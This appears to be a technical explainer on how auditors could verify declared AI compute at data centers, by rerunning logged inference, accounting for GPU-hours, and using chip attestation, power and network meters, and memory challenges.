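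As with training segments, the auditor draws the sample only after the firm has committed to the log. The firm then sends the stored prompt, answer and salts to a protected machine, which reruns the model and reports to the auditor only whether the results match. A rerun takes less computing than the original request because the verifier already has the answer and can feed it in all at once, while generating it takes one pass through the model for each token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites throughput three to five times higher when the answer is fed in this way.

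An auditor can also sample without access to the log. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a system in which the provider publishes a hash of its model and returns a commitment to the model's internal scores with every answer. The auditor sends queries that look like an ordinary customer's, then reveals its identity and demands proof that the declared model produced the answers. By then, the provider has already committed to the scores.

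### Why an honest rerun gives different numbers

Two honest runs often disagree in their last digits, so the auditor can't just compare hashes. Computers round every result to a fixed number of digits, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. The 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

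GPUs usually keep running totals in a higher-precision format, which makes these differences smaller but does not remove them. The order of additions changes with the GPU model, the software version, the number of GPUs and the number of other requests in the same batch. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

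Those researchers also wrote GPU programs whose results do not depend on the batch. If the model, software and device also stay the same, an auditor can check for exact equality. Most providers use several GPU types and change their software often, so the auditor usually needs a tolerance.

### Setting the tolerance

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers inside the model. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, from which the model computes its next token. Rounding errors affect large values less than small ones, which may be what remains after two nearly equal numbers cancel. Each record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full values.

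A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier recomputes the 128 values and rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if the mantissas of the remaining values differ by more than 10 units on average or by a median of more than 8.

In tests of TOPLOC, honest reruns on different GPUs and with different attention software produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding an undisclosed system prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every altered one, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same measurements. The results show a clear gap between honest and altered runs in their data and do not predict the error rate on another model or GPU.

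The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small, and Ong and colleagues expect that telling them apart may require identical hardware. TOPLOC checks the model's internal values but not how the provider chose each token from them.

Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, checks that choice using only the text and a random seed. A model gives each possible token i a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, multiplied by a temperature setting T, and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same noise. It finds its own winner, w, and measures how far the provider's token, p, fell short:

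δ = (ℓ_w + T·g_w) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p).

If the provider and the verifier pick the same token, as they do more than 98% of the time, δ is zero. If the verifier's winner has a total of 12.31, rounding could easily explain a provider's token with a total of 12.30, but not one with 9.80. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs on trusted hardware. This method would also require the example job's log to record the seed.

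Activation-DiFR, the other method, uses a random matrix to compress the model's internal values into a few numbers, which the provider sends with the answer. It needs 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. The table gives results at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Undeclared change | Method | Output tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Token-DiFR | About 300 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | Activation-DiFR | 2 to 4 |
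| Stored values for earlier tokens rounded to 8 bits, 8-billion-parameter models | Token-DiFR | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Same change, 30-billion-parameter model | Activation-DiFR | Up to 16 to 20 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, 30-billion-parameter model on mixed GPUs | Token-DiFR | Not reliably detected |

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for 300 separate checks. An honest firm would set off three alarms on average and a firm with 1% false entries about six, so the auditor could easily confuse the two. The auditor should therefore repeat each suspicious check on the same type of GPU with the same software. Karvonen and colleagues found that matching the provider's setup made even the smallest changes in the table detectable. The auditor can use the attestation reports to find out which hardware and software to match.

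A confirmed mismatch does not prove cheating, because bugs and software differences can also cause one. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed. For the 30-billion-parameter model, they found that an honest implementation in different software deviated about as much as the 8-bit rounding did. The auditor and the firm therefore have to agree beforehand on which differences are acceptable.

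### Adding up the declared work

Sampling the log cannot reveal work that has no entry. To estimate how much unlogged work there could be, the auditor can subtract the verified work from the most the site could have done in the same period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the auditor doesn't need to know what the chips did with it.

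If an auditor estimates from reruns that a day's requests in the example job needed 180 of the 192 available GPU-hours, the other 12 are unexplained. They may include idle time, failed requests and the slowdown from protection. The auditor would have to rerun some requests exactly as the server handled them, because feeding in the finished answer is faster and would underestimate the time the server needed.

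The choice of unit also matters. A developer may declare 10^25 operations for a training run while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, because programs often recompute intermediate results to save memory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests measuring the site's total in chip-hours, using electricity meters on each server protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Chip-hours are coarse, but the industry already bills customers by them.

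The auditor can also sample network traffic. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and the auditor picks packets at random. The operator must then show that each chosen packet belongs to a committed log entry and have a protected machine recompute the work. This can expose an answer that left the site without a log entry. But a training run can keep its results on site, so the auditor also needs checks on the chips.

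### An inventory, and a report from every chip

Compute accounting starts with an inventory, because an auditor would otherwise miss the capacity of unlisted chips. Inspectors can use each GPU's identity certificate to match the physical card to a list and recognise it in later reports. They can get an exact count of the chips they see, but it doesn't cover chips elsewhere.

The auditor can then request an attestation from every listed chip that it belongs to a VM running the declared program. Gloria Z suggests this might establish completeness within one facility. Each report shows only whether one chip was in such a VM at one moment, so the auditor has to request reports repeatedly and at unpredictable times. If a GPU spends 1% of its time outside the declared VM, 300 requests at random times have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Over a 30-day month, that is one request every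 2.4 hours on average. The VM should bind each GPU report to a CPU report, as it does at start-up.

### Usage counters and privacy

A counter on the chip could show the auditor directly how much work a GPU did. Current GPUs have counters, but their readings are poor evidence when the host is untrusted. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress them and that even the H100 has no sealed usage log.

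Researchers have mostly used counters to identify the kind of work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites a system that identified inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, but reading its 24 counters made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Another classifier needed only one reading per second of power, memory use and similar measurements. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), it identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but only 43 to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

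Frequent, detailed readings can also expose private data. If a program does an extra multiplication whenever a bit of a secret key is 1, anyone who reads the multiplication counter after every step can work out the key. Full confidential mode therefore hides the GPU's performance counters from the auditor as well as the host.

As a compromise, attested firmware can read the counters privately and release only one total a day. If it rounds each GPU's use to the nearest percent, there are 101 possible values, so the total discloses less than 7 bits per GPU. However, rounding makes the accounting less precise, because it can hide up to 0.5% of the GPU's capacity, which is half of the undeclared share in Gloria Z's calculation.

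No current GPU has such firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips that would issue verifiable receipts showing what data the chips process and how. The proposal leaves open how to account for computing already used to produce a workload's inputs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the design as still at an early stage.

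### Power and network meters

An auditor can install a power meter outside the chip, where the host's software can't alter the reading. Every operation uses energy, so the energy measured limits how much work the chip could have done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how tight this limit is on A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100.

The energy per operation varies with the number format and the values in the calculation. For 16-bit work it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The auditor has to allow for the higher figure even if the declared work used the lower one. That leaves 1.09 picojoules unexplained for every declared operation, enough for about two of the GPU's lowest-energy operations, at 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the GPU's idle power increases the amount of undeclared work that could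 be hidden, while the time left free on the GPU limits it.

Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a fraction of the work the GPU could do at full speed in the declared format. The last column of the table applies each fraction to Gloria Z's 10,000 GPUs.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Undeclared work that the meter cannot rule out | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1 day |
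| Also the energy of the declared work, from a rerun at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 3.4 days |
| Also that any undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as two transformer blocks the team measured | 0.071 | 16 days |
| Also that the GPU stayed loaded throughout, so its idle power was not at its lowest | 0.059 | 20 days |

The first figure exceeds 1 because the GPU can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. That figure is a worst case, but the team's experiments showed that the true value with only a meter and the number format is at least 0.41. The 0.34 bound requires the auditor to observe the GPU's clock speed, which no available method does reliably. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. All the bounds assume that the declared work ran, which the auditor has to establish by sampling.

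These measurements are of single GPUs and use the chip's own energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues expect an outside meter to be less precise because it also records cooling and power-conversion losses. They do not yet have a formula for a whole facility.

Power readings can identify the kind of work a GPU is doing more readily than the amount. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* cites a test in which a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 GPUs were training and the error rate was 3% for every kind of work, one round of readings would correctly flag 97 GPUs and wrongly flag 297. The auditor would need repeated readings or another check to tell the two groups apart.

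*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also models a meter for a whole data center. Synchronous training alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, so its power draw has a regular rhythm. In the model, a meter outside the operator's control can detect this rhythm, and hiding it is expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart.

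Gloria Z also expects network traffic to show distinct patterns for training and inference, but is unsure how much detail traffic measurements can provide. A network meter can count bytes accurately, but byte counts are a poor measure of computation because even a small prompt can require a great deal of arithmetic. A job that fits on one eight-GPU server also exchanges its intermediate results over NVLink, which a meter on the building's network cannot monitor.

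### Memory challenges

An auditor can check what a GPU is storing instead of measuring what it does. Monfared and colleagues place a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At unpredictable times, the auditor sends a fresh random number, and the GPU must quickly return a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the data has moved to the server's main memory, it has to cross the much slower PCIe bus, and the answer arrives late.

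On an H100 with a 60 GB block, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory. The challenges used little power and barely slowed the models running alongside them. Monfared and colleagues did not set a formal threshold or calculate false-positive and false-negative rates, so the auditor doesn't yet know how often an honest GPU would fail.

The block also takes memory away from honest work. In the example job, each GPU has about 72 GB of protected memory and holds 17.5 GB of weights, so a 60 GB block would not fit. Gloria Z suggests using the model's weights as the stored data. The auditor would then learn that the declared model is in GPU memory, but would need a protected machine with a copy of the weights to check the answer.

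A GPU's cores can be idle even when its memory is full, so Monfared and colleagues tested puzzles that require continuous computing, including large matrix multiplications. Other work on the GPU delays the solutions, so a late one suggests undeclared activity. Because the puzzles use considerable power and slow down legitimate work, they are better suited to GPUs that the operator has declared idle than to a server that customers are using.

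### Tested checks and proposals

No one has published a test of any of the completeness checks across a full data center. Recomputation has come closest to ordinary use, because Karvonen and colleagues also tried it in a small case study on commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Check | What it discloses to the auditor | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing entries | Pass or fail, if a protected machine does the rerun | Several GPU types and commercial services |
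| Chip inventory | The size and make-up of the firm's fleet | Proposal |
| Attestation from every chip | Chip identities and firmware versions | Individual servers; use across a site is a proposal |
| On-chip counters | Detailed readings can reveal keys or model design | Workload classifiers; a sealed usage log is a proposal |
| Power metering | When the chips are busy, and the rhythm of training | Individual GPUs; the data-center version is a model |
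| Network metering | Timing and volume of traffic | Proposal |
| Memory challenges | Whether the challenge data is still in GPU memory | Individual GPUs |

In mid-2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated compute accounting as moderately feasible and less than a year away. Given the later measurements, that looks optimistic for a bound of 1%. Gloria Z lists completeness as a problem with no settled design, but argues that combining several checks would help because the operator would have to keep a false account consistent across all of them.

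For the example server, the auditor could ask all eight GPUs for reports at random times, rerun 300 log entries and compare the estimated GPU-hours with the 192 available each day. These steps would expose a substituted model or a GPU that often leaves the declared VM. A few percent of the GPU time would remain unexplained, because the auditor can't predict the server's speed that accurately. Eight GPUs could perform only a tiny fraction of the 10^24-operation threshold in that time, but 10,000 GPUs with the same percentage unexplained could exceed it within weeks.
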